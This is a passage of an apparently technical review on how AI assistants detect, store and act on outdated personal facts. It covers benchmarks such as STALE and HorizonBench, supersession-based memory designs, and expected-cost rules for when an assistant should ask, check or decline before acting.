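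STALE's scores do not depend much on the leniency of its automatic judge. The judge agreed with human markers on 95.8% of 240 answers, and in eight of the ten disagreements it had rejected an answer that the markers accepted. The larger weakness is that every scenario contains a real change. On the direct questions, the judge passes an answer that says the old fact is "possibly" no longer valid, so a model that doubted every remembered fact could score very well. The benchmark has no questions on unchanged facts to show whether a model is doing this.

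Chao and colleagues also examined attention in two Qwen3.5 models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters. They measured how strongly the question's tokens attended to the conversation containing the old fact and to the one containing the new fact, using the neighbouring conversations as a baseline. Both received clearly more attention than their neighbours. Tokens in the new conversation attended little to the old one, so there was no clear sign that the models had reconciled the two before the question arrived. On ordinary requests, correct answers tended to go with relatively more attention to the new conversation, especially in the middle layers.

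This is weaker evidence about causes than the experiments by Guo and colleagues, because Chao and colleagues measured attention without changing it. For each conflict type, they sampled at most 20 scenarios with correct answers and at most 20 with incorrect answers. They also left out the questions that assume the old fact, because the models passed too few of them to compare.

### Results since May 2026

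STALE tested models from early 2026 and before, with its best model released in February and GPT-5.4 in March. In September, *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) still cited 55.2% as the best model's result, but *TRACE* (2026) reported much higher scores that month for a system that manages a model's memory. *TRACE* divided STALE's 200 propagated conflicts into three groups, and its system, using a Gemini model, scored 91% and 90% on the first two. On questions that assume the old fact, it scored more than 90% in those two groups, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 14% across all 200 conflicts.

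The two sets of scores come from different set-ups. Chao and colleagues gave Gemini the whole chat history, while TRACE's system decides which memories remain valid. The way a system handles memory evidently affects its scores a great deal, because two other methods in the same comparison scored below 10% on both groups and a third scored 78% and 70%. The high scores show that systems can solve most of these problems, but not how well a newer model would do with only the chat history.

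Another reason to expect May's figures to date quickly is that findings about LLMs often do. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) repeated 50 widely cited findings on 20 models. By September 2026, 44% of the effects had largely disappeared and another 34% had weakened. One that had largely disappeared was difficulty finding facts in the middle of a long text. A developer should rerun STALE on a current model before assuming that the model has the weaknesses in the table.

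### When a question assumes the old fact

People often build assumptions into questions, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's 30% on STALE may not show how often assistants will go along with a stale fact in ordinary use. STALE's questions refer to "the user" in the third person, as if the person asking had missed the news of the broken leg. Chao and colleagues also dated the questions so that the change would still apply. An assistant should reject the assumption under those conditions.

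A user who writes "since I cycle to work every day" probably knows whether it is true. Suppose the user broke a leg, and the assistant puts the chance that they are cycling again at 1% after two weeks and 60% after six months. If people are 50 times more likely to write that sentence when it is true than when it is false, it raises the estimate to about 34% at two weeks and 99% at six months. The same sentence from a stranger who knew nothing about the user would not change either estimate.

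After six months, the assistant should accept the premise and record a new observation date for the cycling. If it rejected the premise, it would be treating the broken leg as current when that fact is out of date.

The assistant should reject a question's premise when the change in the user's situation is clear and recent and the question contains no independent evidence against that change. For example, a relative may ask on the user's behalf, another AI agent may work from an old profile, or the user may paste in last year's training plan. The assistant should answer for the current situation and say why.

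The assistant should ask when the user's premise and the recorded change are both credible and the answer depends on which is true. Say Ines mentioned last week that her doctor had doubled her sertraline dose, and today she asks about a painkiller while assuming the old dose. She may have made a mistake, or her doctor may have reversed the decision. The cyclist's sentence after two weeks is a similar case if the request is for a route to work tomorrow. If the request is for a bicycle maintenance plan, another of STALE's examples, the assistant can write one without asking, because the bicycle will need oil no matter who rides it or when.

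Models seem to ask too rarely. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), the main strategy was to act on a user's preference, rather than ask or hedge, in 83% of responses when the preference was well established, 59% when the evidence for it was uncertain and 52% when later evidence had revised it. Human annotators also found models acting on evidence that the user had since contradicted.

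Attention may explain part of STALE's low scores here. When Guo and colleagues repeated an old preference shortly before the question, Qwen2.5-7B gave an old value in 76% to 95% of dialogues. When they mentioned a different preference nearby instead, it did so in 16%. A question that assumes the old fact also puts the old value beside the request.

The repeated preference was ambiguous, however, because a reader could have taken it as a return to the old choice. When the researchers labelled it as historical, the rate fell to 25.5%. In a separate test, they moved such a labelled mention closer to the question without changing its wording, and the rate rose from 14.8% to 36.7%, so position alone made this small model err more often. GPT-4o gave no old values in either position.

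### How much an event implies

STALE treats each new message as proof that the old fact is no longer true, but in some of its examples the fact could still hold. In one, a user who had grown used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion that dry heat has driven indoors and into a boot. Bark scorpions live in the deserts of the American Southwest, so the intended conclusion is that the user has moved, but the user could also be on holiday there.

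An assistant needs less evidence to doubt a remembered fact than to replace it. Suppose 1,000 people told an assistant a year ago that they lived in Portland, and that 10 of them have since moved to the desert and 2 are visiting it today. If residents and visitors are equally likely to report a scorpion, five out of six people who report one have moved. But visitors may find scorpions more remarkable, and if they are five times as likely to mention one, the share who have moved falls to half. In either case, the assistant should stop assuming Portland's weather when it gives advice about the house, but it has too little evidence to save "User lives in Arizona".

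The broken leg raises a different problem because a fracture usually heals, so the user has only suspended cycling to work. An assistant that deletes the cycling entry will still recommend taxis and buses long after the leg has healed. STALE can't detect this mistake, since its questions all fall within the period when the change still applies. A better record would keep the habit, add the interruption and estimate when it will end.

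Changes in preferences are harder still to recognise, because life events affect preferences less predictably than a cast affects cycling. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) simulated 360 users over six months, during which events such as a new job could change several preferences at once. The user mentioned the event in a conversation but did not state the new preferences. Models then received the whole history and chose which of five replies best suited the user now. One wrong reply usually matched the preference from before the event.

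Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the 25 models tested by April 2026, with 52.8%. Ten scored below the 20% expected from guessing. When a preference had changed, more than a third of the models' wrong answers were the outdated reply, compared with the quarter expected from random errors. The models still did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones in a version where the question came at most two weeks after the user first stated the preference, so a long history was not the only obstacle.

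The models averaged 28.9% on preferences that had not changed and 26.0% on those that had, which casts doubt on Li and colleagues' conclusion that failure to update is the main bottleneck. Most of the difficulty must come from something else. One source is the selection of questions, since the researchers kept only those that five models all answered wrongly without the history. When they required only three of the five to fail, average accuracy rose by 11.9 points.

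Clearer wording helped a little with updating. Li and colleagues rewrote the same conversations so that users either stated their preferences plainly or only hinted at them. The gap between unchanged and changed preferences was 1.8 points with plain statements and 3.6 with hints.

People found the task hard too. When three annotators voted on each question, the majority chose the correct reply 56% to 64% of the time, partly because more than one reading of the user's current preference was plausible. In one example, a restaurant owner liked storytelling when she needed emotional support. After a fire, an award and a decision to run for the city council, the simulation changed her preference to step-by-step plans. A candidate for office may well want practical advice, but that doesn't clearly mean she stopped liking stories, and the reply marked as correct itself begins by asking her to picture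 the Liberty Bell.

A broken leg is much stronger evidence that someone's commute has changed than a council campaign is that they want to be comforted differently. When the evidence is as weak as in the second case, an assistant can reasonably keep the old preference until the user reacts to it, even if that counts as an error on the benchmark.

### Plans, moods and exceptions

An assistant trained only to catch missed changes may start to infer changes that haven't happened. Suppose it has stored "User lives in Leeds" and the user writes, "I'm thinking about moving to London." Replacing Leeds with London would be an error, since people who have already moved to London don't say this. The remark has a likelihood ratio below 1 for a move, so it makes it more likely that the user still lives in Leeds.

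A user who mentions considering a move is also less likely to still live in Leeds later. If 10% of people in this user's position leave the city each year, the chance of still living there after six months is 0.95. If 40% of those who say they are considering a move leave each year, the chance is 0.77. The assistant should therefore keep Leeds as the user's home with a new observation date, save the plan separately with its own date, and lower its confidence in Leeds more quickly from then on.

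If Ines writes after a bad shift that she can't stand nursing any more, her message shows that she still works as a nurse. She may resign next month, or she may feel better after some sleep. Saving "User dislikes nursing" would record one evening's mood as a lasting trait, and job suggestions based on it could annoy her for a year.

Another common mistake is to treat a single exception as a lasting change. STALE's instructions for filtering conversations give "I ate a steak today" as an example that contradicts "User is vegetarian". This caution is sensible when choosing filler for a benchmark, but it would be a bad rule for updating memory, because vegetarians sometimes eat meat. *MemRR* (2026), another memory benchmark, has a better rule, which is that the extracting model should record a single purchase or meal as a past event, and record a habit only when the conversation clearly supports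 one.

Repeated exceptions are stronger evidence of a change than a single one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the user has given up vegetarianism, and that people who have given it up are five times as likely to mention eating meat in a given week as people who haven't. One mention raises the chance to 36%, and three mentions in separate weeks raise it to 93%. Three remarks about the same barbecue should count as one mention.

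A test for this kind of mistake needs cases where nothing lasting has changed. *HabitusMem* (2026) builds such cases by altering one detail of a conversation and keeping the later question the same. In some pairs, the user buys a product for themselves in one version and as a gift in the other. A system that records a taste for the product in both versions has wrongly inferred the user's taste from a gift. Other cases compare a preference that is still active with one that the user has withdrawn or replaced, so a system can't pass by always updating or never updating.

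## Storing facts so that outdated ones are not used as current

After an assistant recognises a change, it has to record it in a way that keeps the old value out of later answers. Suppose Ines says on 5 December 2026 that she now works at a primary school. If the assistant only adds this to its memory, the memory lists two employers, and a search for her workplace can return either. Most designs use *supersession*, which means marking the old value as past when storing a newer one for the same attribute.

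### Keyed supersession, step by step

In keyed supersession, every changeable fact has a key that names a slot, such as "Ines, employer", and each slot holds one current value. Deng and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*, built a reference system on this rule, which several memory products and research systems already use. When Ines mentions the school, a system of this kind does the following:

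1. It extracts a fact from her message, "User works at a primary school".
2. It assigns the fact to the slot "Ines, employer".
3. It looks up the active fact in that slot, "User works at the hospital", and compares the two values. If they matched, it would only update the date on which it last observed the fact.
4. Because they differ, it closes the hospital's active period on 5 December 2026.
5. It opens an active period for the school on the same day, with no end date.

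Ordinary searches then no longer return the hospital entry, but it stays in the store as history, so the assistant can still help Ines list her previous employers on a form.

A fact is active at time *t* when *a* ≤ *t* < *b*, where *a* is the time its active period starts and *b* is the time it ends. A new fact starts with *b* = ∞. The system closes the old fact at the moment it opens the new one, so no slot can have two active values at once, provided that the system applies updates one at a time. Deng and Sinchaisri prove this, but they stress that it guarantees only that the store is consistent, so the active value can still be false.

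The reason is that a fact's active period in the store differs from its validity period in the world.

| The hospital job | Starts | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Validity period | March 2019, when Ines began work there | End of January 2026, when she resigned |
| Active period | 10 June 2025, when she mentioned the job | 5 December 2026, when she mentioned the school |

The store listed Ines's hospital job as current for ten months after she left it, even though every step of the procedure worked correctly. Database designers have long distinguished between when a fact is true ("valid time") and when the database records it ("transaction time"). An assistant can save both if the user says when the fact became true. If Ines says that she started at the school in September, the assistant can record September as the start of the new job's valid time, though it still won't know when she left the hospital.

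Stated dates also matter when information arrives out of order, such as when an assistant reads an old email after a newer chat. A system that orders facts by arrival would replace the newer value with the older one. When Deng and Sinchaisri shuffled the order of the messages for 30% of their test facts, the share of prompts containing the right value and no wrong ones fell by 13 percentage points. Ordering the updates by their stated times restored the share to its earlier level.

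### What supersession achieves when the keys are right

Most memory tests score the final answer, which can hide a faulty memory if the model happens to pick the right value from a mix of current and outdated ones. Deng and Sinchaisri instead examined the stored facts that reached the prompt. They generated messages containing facts such as meeting times, rooms and deadlines, and revised 80% of these facts one to four times. Then they made 1,200 requests to complete a sentence such as "the standup with Alex is at".

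In their October 2026 results, 70.3% of prompts contained a superseded value when the system ignored the keys, usually alongside the current one, and none did when the keys were correct. The 70.3% partly reflects how often the facts changed. The researchers counted a prompt as clean if it contained the current value, no old value and no value belonging to someone else. When they reweighted the results for a store in which 70% of facts never change, 60.3% of prompts were clean without keys and 87.7% with them. Nearly all the remaining errors with keys came from people who shared a first name, which supersession does not fix. Ines's assistant would have the same problem if she also had a colleague called Sam.

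Two small open models answered better with cleaner prompts. One with 7 billion parameters gave the current value in 92.9% of answers with keyed memory and 70.4% without it. An instruction to prefer the most recent dated entry helped much less. With a simple keyword search, the instruction raised correct answers from 62.9% to 65.4%, while limiting the same search to active facts raised them to 84.2%. Recent models seldom confuse a few successive values, so a current frontier model would probably follow the instruction better. These figures may therefore overstate what such a model gains from supersession.

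### Missed merges and false merges

The result of zero depends on the system putting each revision in the same slot as the fact it revises. A *missed merge* puts them in different slots, so the old value stays active. For example, if the system files the hospital under "Ines, employer" and the school under "Ines, workplace", it will treat both as current. A *false merge* puts an unrelated fact in an occupied slot, so the system closes a value that is still true.

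Deng and Sinchaisri deliberately introduced missed merges and false merges. At a missed-merge rate of 5%, 10% of prompts contained an old value. This rose to 37% at a rate of 20% and 59% at a rate of 40%. At a false-merge rate of 5%, the current value was missing for 6.1% of requests, and at a rate of 20% it was missing for 22.5%.

Slots that are too broad routinely merge separate facts. In one test, a single slot for a person's meetings combined two separate meetings, and the system retrieved the current value only half the time. This can be dangerous for personal facts. If the assistant has one slot for "Ines, medicine", an entry about a new hay fever tablet will close the entry about sertraline, and a later check for drug interactions will leave out sertraline. Slots for medicines, friends and children need to hold several values, and each value should stay active until there is evidence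 that it has ended.

Language models were good at spotting revisions but poor at building a reliable store. Deng and Sinchaisri compared hand-written rules with four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on reworded messages. The models gave at least 98% of messages the right key, compared with 80.7% for the rules. But at most 64.4% of the models' resulting prompts were clean, compared with 78.1% for the rules. The researchers attribute the difference in clean prompts to the kind of mistake each method made. The rules missed 245 keys but never chose a wrong slot, while the models missed few keys but put between 13 and 93 messages in the wrong slot.

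That explanation seems incomplete. The best of the four models chose the wrong slot for only about 1% of messages, yet the current value was missing for 27.5% of requests. A misfiled message can displace only its own value and one other, which is far too few to explain so many losses. Something else in the stores built by models must have contributed. The result still shows that a high score for recognising revisions does not guarantee a usable memory.

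These tests used a fixed set of six slots. Conversations with an assistant can be about anything, so the model also has to invent slot names, or keys, and reuse them. Deng and Sinchaisri tested this on LongMemEval, a public set of chats between users and assistants, using 32 questions whose answers changed between an earlier and a later message. One 7-billion-parameter model gave 1,198 messages 1,025 different keys. It never gave the same key to both the earlier and later message for any question.

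Showing the model existing keys raised its *merge recall*, the share of the 32 pairs that received the same key, to 0.062 (two pairs). No other method tested did better. Showing existing keys also led the model to merge unrelated facts, raising the share of keys that messages from unrelated questions had in common from 4% to 29%. The old value still appeared in the prompt for 59% of the questions.

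The test used only 32 questions and two small models, so it is weak evidence of how well a frontier model would do. But it shows why the 70.3% and the zero can't predict a real assistant's performance. A product can reduce the problem by defining slots for common subjects such as employer, home and partner, and storing unusual facts without keys.

### Finding the old fact without changing it

Many memory systems have a model compare each new fact with similar old ones and decide which to update, without fixed slots. Chao and colleagues tested five existing memory systems on STALE, their benchmark of implied changes. LightMem did best, scoring 17.8% with GPT-4o-mini as its model, and they examined how this updating process went wrong in it.

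When new information arrived, LightMem found the corresponding old entry among the three most similar entries in 60.5% of cases, but it classified only 3.3% of those old entries as needing an update. Out of 1,000 changes, it would therefore have found about 605 old entries and updated about 20 of them.

As a result, both versions were still available when the question was asked. For questions that mentioned the old fact, the new evidence was among the 20 retrieved entries 77.5% of the time. For direct questions about whether the old fact was still true, the old evidence ranked first in 88.2% of cases and the new evidence in 5.2%, presumably because the question's wording resembled the old conversation. Even when the new evidence was retrieved, LightMem failed 56.1% of the direct questions and 99% of those that assumed the old fact was still true.

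Better ranking alone would not have solved this. On ordinary requests, such as how to get to the office, old evidence ranked first only 25.5% of the time. Even when LightMem had retrieved the new evidence, it failed 78.6% of these requests. A stronger model might have used the evidence better, but it would have had to resolve the same conflict for every question.

### Searching for everything a change affects

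CUPMem, Chao and colleagues' system, resolves the conflict once, when the new message arrives. It sorts facts into broad areas of life, such as health, and into slots within each area. After extracting a possible change from a message, it looks for old facts in the slots the message directly concerns, in the slots a model predicts the change will affect, and among the most similar facts anywhere in the store. For the cyclist with the broken leg, the message concerns the slot for health, and the system also checks the slots for commuting and exercise.

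A model then gives each of these old facts one of four verdicts. In the examples below, Ines has mentioned her new class of seven-year-olds.

| Verdict | What happens to the old fact | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | It stays active | "Lives with her partner Sam" |
| Stale | It becomes history and nothing takes its place | "Works night shifts" |
| Replace | It becomes history and a new value takes its place | "Works as a hospital nurse" gives way to "Works as a primary school teacher" |
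| Unknown | The assistant may no longer assume it, but has no new value | "Takes the bus to the hospital for work" |

The "unknown" verdict is useful because a message often casts doubt on an old fact without revealing what is currently true. In Ines's case, the assistant can stop planning around the hospital bus without guessing how she gets to work now.

CUPMem answers the user's later questions using active facts and treats stale ones as history. When a question assumes a retired fact, CUPMem rejects the assumption.

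With GPT-4o-mini, CUPMem scored 68.0% on STALE, compared with 8.7% for the same model reading the chat history directly. The history was shortened to fit the model but always included both the old and the new conversation, so missing evidence doesn't explain its low score. Most of the gain came from questions that mention the old fact. When a question assumed the old fact was still true, CUPMem scored 78% for changes to the same attribute and 75% for propagated conflicts, while the plain model scored zero on both. On ordinary requests, CUPMem scored only 32% and 43%, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro without any memory system. Like the plain models, it often failed to apply a change it had recognised.

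### Following recorded dependencies

CUPMem relies on a model's general knowledge to work out what else a change affects. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, describe a system that instead stores facts as a network and follows recorded links from each fact to whatever depends on it. The approach goes back to the truth maintenance systems of the 1970s, which recorded the reasons for each conclusion so that a program could withdraw the conclusion if a reason no longer held.

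Suppose the assistant has stored that Ines works at the hospital, inferred from this that she needs a flat nearby, and used that to draw up a shortlist of flats. When she mentions the school, a model compares the message with each stored fact and finds that it updates her employer. PACMI marks the hospital job "superseded" and follows its links. The need for a flat near the hospital becomes "needs verification", because the original reason for it is gone but it could still be true. The shortlist becomes "historical only". Anything not linked to the old job stays active, even if its wording is similar, such as a note that Ines's sister works at a hospital.

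These labels change how high a fact ranks in later searches. For questions about the present, active facts gain 0.12 points and facts that need verification gain 0.04, while historical facts lose 0.10 and superseded facts lose 0.22. For questions about the past, the system favours historical and superseded facts.

PACMI made 3 errors on 300 test questions, compared with 29 for the best competing system. Removing the step that follows its links raised the errors only to 11, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.057). Removing its separate check for questions that assume an outdated fact had a much larger effect, raising errors from 3 to 50 on the 100 questions of that kind. Each test case had only six old memories and the system retrieved five entries, so the model nearly always received the new evidence even without following links. Following links may matter more in a store with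 thousands of facts.

The researchers also wrote the links into the test data, so it is unclear how well an assistant could record them itself. Recording links should be easiest for facts the assistant infers, because it knows at that moment what it inferred them from. If it infers "User works nights" from a roster, it can save the roster as the source. But nobody is likely to have recorded a dependency that follows from how the world works, such as cycling to work depending on having two sound legs. Recorded links therefore suit the assistant's own inferences, and a search like CUPMem's suits these other dependencies.

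The clearest result in this test was that overwriting old memories loses answers about the past. One comparison system, which let a model rewrite memories in place, answered every question about the present correctly but only 42% of those about the past. PACMI answered all the questions about the past. Similarly, an assistant that replaced "hospital nurse" with "teacher" would be unable to help Ines with a CV, and it could not restore the old fact if the change was a mistake.

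### ChatGPT's background updating

ChatGPT's redesigned memory can revise a fact without a new message about it, through a background process OpenAI calls "dreaming". In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. Android Authority's *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* (2026) reported that the earlier memory system was unlikely to register when a trip had ended. OpenAI illustrates the difference with a user who is back home in California and asks for a takeaway that is still open. The older system leads to suggestions for 5:19 on a Sunday morning in Singapore, while the new one leads to restaurants near the user's home.

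OpenAI tested how well ChatGPT answers when the passage of time changes the right answer. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* gives scores of 52.2% for the 2025 memory and 75.1% for the version launched in June 2026. AI Tool Briefing's *ChatGPT Memory Just Got a Major Overhaul* gives 9.4% for the original 2024 memory. AI Tool Briefing is a little-known blog, but its numbers for a related test of factual recall match The Decoder's. ChatGPT has improved greatly on OpenAI's own test, but the June version still failed about a quarter of the time. A single score also can't show whether ChatGPT does equally well on open-ended facts, such as where someone works, and dated ones, such as a trip.

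The Singapore revision is an inference, because the user may have cancelled the trip. The assistant would then have a false memory that the user went. "You were planning to go to Singapore in July 2026" would be accurate either way, and would still stop the assistant from recommending Singapore restaurants in August.

Updating memory in the background also leaves a delay between a user's message and the next revision. Deng and Sinchaisri tested the effect of this delay by serving requests from memory prepared just before the latest relevant message. Whenever that message had revised a fact, the prompt contained the old value. In a product, the message is still visible in the same chat, so the risk arises mainly when the user opens a new chat before memory has been updated. A system can avoid this by saving simple corrections immediately and leaving slower consolidation to the background.

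### Revising on inference or on explicit correction

CUPMem and PACMI both retire facts that the user never said were wrong. *Jarvis* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a voice assistant that is more cautious about changing saved records. In the paper's example, a user who normally spends $40 on snacks for a game night says "only sixty tonight". Jarvis applies the $60 to that evening's shopping and leaves the usual $40 in memory. This avoids what the paper calls "memory drift", in which a temporary exception overwrites a lasting fact.

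Jarvis does this by limiting what its model can do. A program lists the permitted operations, such as changing a running task or saving something to memory, and the model assigns each a probability. The program carries out the most likely one only if its probability is at least 0.8. Otherwise it leaves existing tasks unchanged and passes the message to another model, which can answer it or ask the user what they meant.

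The most cautious policy would replace a stored fact only when the user explicitly corrects it. The vegetarian who mentions one steak would keep the vegetarian entry, since the steak may have been for someone else. But the assistant would also keep treating Seattle as home for the user who is setting up utilities in Portland, and it would never remove the cyclist's outdated commute, because people rarely mention every consequence of a change.

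In Deng and Sinchaisri's tests, when an old value reached the prompt, a 7-billion-parameter model repeated it in 45 of 154 answers (29%), and a 3-billion-parameter model did so in 44%. The models often gave the current value instead because it was usually in the prompt too. A false merge leaves the current value out of the prompt, so no model can choose it. Deng and Sinchaisri also let small models decide freely whether a new message should update any of the five most similar facts. Only 29% to 43% of the resulting prompts were clean, a smaller share than with any method that assigned keys.

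This favours caution about closing a fact, but an assistant can mark a fact as doubtful without closing it. It can replace the old value immediately after an explicit correction, and change the value to "unknown" or "needs verification" when a change is only implied. The user in Portland would then stop getting advice on Seattle's weather, and the assistant could easily restore Seattle if the apartment turned out to be for a daughter at university.

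### Why silent expiry goes unnoticed

All the ways of retiring a fact described so far, apart from ChatGPT's background updating, depend on new information from the user or another source. If Sam moves out and Ines never mentions it, no new fact enters the slot "Ines, partner", so the entry's active period never ends. CUPMem has no message from which to extract a change, PACMI has no new evidence from which to follow links, and a policy based on explicit correction has no correction to apply. The assistant's store remains consistent but still records that Ines lives with Sam.

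Deng and Sinchaisri's result of zero superseded values doesn't contradict this. Every change in their benchmark arrived as a message, so the benchmark didn't test facts that go out of date without one. In such a store, "active" means only that the system has recorded no change to the fact.

ChatGPT's background process can stop treating the Singapore trip as current because the entry includes an end date. The same would work for Ines's marathon if the assistant had saved the race date. Her job, relationship and medicine have no end date to save, and running the process more often would not provide one.

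A store can give such facts a review date, based on how quickly facts of that kind tend to change. At the rates assumed earlier for Ines, the probability that a fact is still true falls to 0.8 after about six months for the sertraline, two years for the hospital job and more than four years for Sam. On the review date, the system could change the fact's label from "active" to "needs verification", even if it had received no new information. This would not detect that Sam had left, but it would stop the store from presenting an old entry as being as reliable as one from last week.

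The review date has to be calculated from the observation date, not from the last time a background process rewrote the entry. If Ines mentions in passing that Sam is cooking dinner, the assistant has a new observation and should set the next review for more than four years after that mention.

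## Deciding whether to use a fact, check it, ask, or leave it out

Once a stored fact's label has changed to "needs verification", the assistant still has to decide what to do when that fact would affect an answer. Suppose Ines hasn't mentioned her new school, so the assistant's latest information about her work is the hospital job from June 2025. She now asks for help with sleeping better next week. The assistant has six choices:

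| Choice | What the reply would contain |
|---|---|
| Use the fact silently | A sleep plan for someone who works hospital shifts |
| Use it and state its date | The same plan, with a note that it relies on the job she mentioned in June 2025 |
| Answer conditionally | One plan for shift work and another for regular hours |
| Check an outside source | A plan that fits next week's entries in her calendar, if she has given the assistant access |
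| Ask her | A question about her working hours next week |
| Answer without it | General advice on sleep that suits any job |

It can also combine them, for example by giving general advice and then asking about her hours.

### The expected-cost rule

The simplest decision is between using the fact silently and asking about it. Let *p* be the probability that the fact still holds, *W* the cost of a wrong answer and *A* the cost of asking. Silent use causes harm only if the fact is false, which has probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*W*. Asking costs *A* whether or not the fact is true. If the user always answers correctly, the assistant should ask when

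(1 − *p*)*W* > *A*, or equivalently *W* > *A*/(1 − *p*)

Only the ratio of *W* to *A* matters, so we can set *A* to 1, where 1 is the trouble of reading and answering one short question. A *W* of 10 then means a mistake that is as much trouble as ten such questions. The age of Ines's job entry and her silence about it gave an estimate of *p* = 0.87, so the threshold for *W* is 1/0.13, or about 7.7.

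| Use of the fact | *p* | *W* | Expected cost of silent use | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her job, in a joke about hospital coffee | 0.87 | 1 | 0.13 | Use it |
| Her job, in a sleep plan for shift work | 0.87 | 10 | 1.3 | Ask, by a small margin |
| Her job, in pension advice | 0.87 | 300 | 39 | Ask |
| Sertraline, in a check for drug interactions | 0.52 | 1,000 | 480 | Ask |

The values of *W* are invented, but their order is plausible. A joke that no longer fits does Ines almost no harm. A plan for night shifts she no longer works wastes a few minutes and perhaps some sleep. Pension advice that assumes she will stay in the hospital's scheme for many more years could leave her with too little saved.

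The assistant seldom needs a precise value of *p*. It should ask before giving the pension advice at any *p* below 0.997 and never ask before telling the joke. The estimate matters only for the sleep plan, which is close to the threshold. At *p* = 0.95, the expected loss from using the fact falls to 0.5 and the assistant should use it, while at *p* = 0.78 the expected loss rises to 2.2.

For the sertraline entry, *p* is so low that any mistake costing more than about 2.1 would justify a question. But if Ines asks about paracetamol, the assistant would give the same advice whatever she replied, because people can generally take paracetamol with sertraline and other common antidepressants. Even though the entry is very uncertain, asking which antidepressant she takes would then be a *needless question*, one whose answer could not have changed the response enough to justify the interruption.

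The rule is a special case of the *value of information*, a concept from decision theory. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, define it for a question *q* as

VoI(*q*) = Σ P(*y*) V(*b*_y) − V(*b*)

Here *b* is what the assistant currently believes, *b*_y is what it would believe after answer *y*, and V is the expected value of its best available action. The assistant asks the question when VoI(*q*) exceeds the burden of asking. If the assistant's best action without asking is to use the fact silently, the formula reduces to (1 − *p*)*W*.

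Many systems instead ask whenever their confidence falls below a fixed level, so they would apply the same threshold to the hospital joke and the pension advice. Dong and colleagues compared their method with such systems on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The tests used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now old models.

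### Unanswered questions, corrections and conditional answers

The basic rule assumes that a question always gets a correct answer. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) drops this assumption for a robot that has failed at a task and can ask a person why. The paper assumes that 80% of answers are correct, 15% are uninformative and 5% are wrong. After an uninformative answer, the robot has to act on its original guess.

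With the same rates for Ines, the expected loss from asking becomes *A* + 0.15(1 − *p*)*W* + 0.05*W*. At *p* = 0.87, the threshold for *W* rises from 7.7 to 16.5. Above *p* = 0.94, asking is never worthwhile, because wrong answers would add more expected harm than correct answers would prevent. But people rarely get their own employer wrong. If 15% of questions go unanswered and none get a wrong answer, the threshold rises only to 9.0.

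People seem to answer clarifying questions when they need the result. In *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL* (2026), healthcare professionals used an assistant to query a clinical database. They resolved 40 of 42 clarification exchanges, 36 of them in a single round. Those questions were about queries the professionals had just written, so people may be less willing to answer one about a partner or an illness.

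A user's answer to an agent's question can make the result worse. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users, and 9% of the users' answers conflicted with the task. Runs with a conflicting answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the others. In one case, an agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users named 2025 or 2026, but the website only had data for 2024, so all four runs failed. The agents succeeded when they carried out the original request without asking.

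Users can also correct a mistake after seeing the answer. Suppose Ines has a 90% chance of noticing that her sleep plan assumes night shifts, and correcting it is a loss of 2 for her. The expected loss from using the fact is then 0.13 × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10) = 0.36, so the assistant should give the plan instead of asking. This depends on Ines seeing the assumption. She would probably notice night shifts in a sleep plan, but she might not notice an employer's contribution in a pension forecast. Stating the fact and its date makes a correction more likely and adds only one line to the answer.

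Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant that compares the value of asking now with the value of answering and perhaps being corrected. They tested it on ambiguous questions, with another model playing the user. When the simulated users could correct answers, the assistant asked fewer questions and needed fewer clarifications in total, counting the corrections, while the other methods all needed more. Longer reasoning did not replace this comparison. GPT-5.4-mini asked for very few clarifications at its higher reasoning settings, and its answers were less accurate than the new assistant's.

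A conditional answer can make a question unnecessary. If Ines asks how much to pay into her pension, the assistant can explain what applies if she is still at the hospital and what applies if she has left. She has to read a little more, but she gets help without having to reply first. This works best when there are few possibilities and a short answer for each. The assistant could not write a useful plan for every job she might have taken since June 2025.

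An assistant can also answer and ask in the same reply. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) tested this in a health assistant with 12 participants. The participants disagreed about where on the screen the answer should go, but all preferred seeing it immediately to clicking a button to reveal it. For the pension question, the assistant could give the conditional answer and then ask whether Ines still works at the hospital.

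### Actions that cannot be undone

A later correction is useless if the assistant has already done something irreversible. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent about to send a parcel to an address its user gave it sixty days ago. If the parcel contains routine printed documents, checking the address is probably not worth the effort. If the contents are valuable, the agent should confirm the same sixty-day-old address first, and should not send the parcel if it can't.

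They prove that as the cost of a mistake rises, the best choice can change from acting, to checking first, to not acting. Suppose the address has a 13% chance of being wrong. A check costs 1 and gives the right result 95% of the time, and not sending the parcel costs 5. The agent should send the parcel unchecked if a misdelivery would cost less than about 15, and check first if it would cost between 15 and about 490. Above 490, it should decline without checking, because even the 0.8% chance of error that remains after a check confirms the address is too great a risk.

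A perfect check would remain worthwhile no matter how valuable the parcel was. A user's own answer about where they live is close to perfect, so an assistant should almost always ask before taking an irreversible action that depends on an old personal fact. An address found in an old email is weaker evidence and might not be enough to justify sending something valuable.

The researchers tested their system on simulated tasks such as sending messages. In one experiment they changed only the size of the loss from a mistake. The system checked none of the low-loss actions, 16% of the medium-loss ones and 63% of the high-loss ones. It carried out no harmful high-loss actions, while a version that ignored the size of the loss carried out 64% of them. In a larger test, the system prevented every harmful action that resulted from an outdated fact, but it carried out an approved action in only 44%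 of cases. About two thirds of the actions originally proposed in that test were unsafe, which justified much of this caution.

### Who can settle the question

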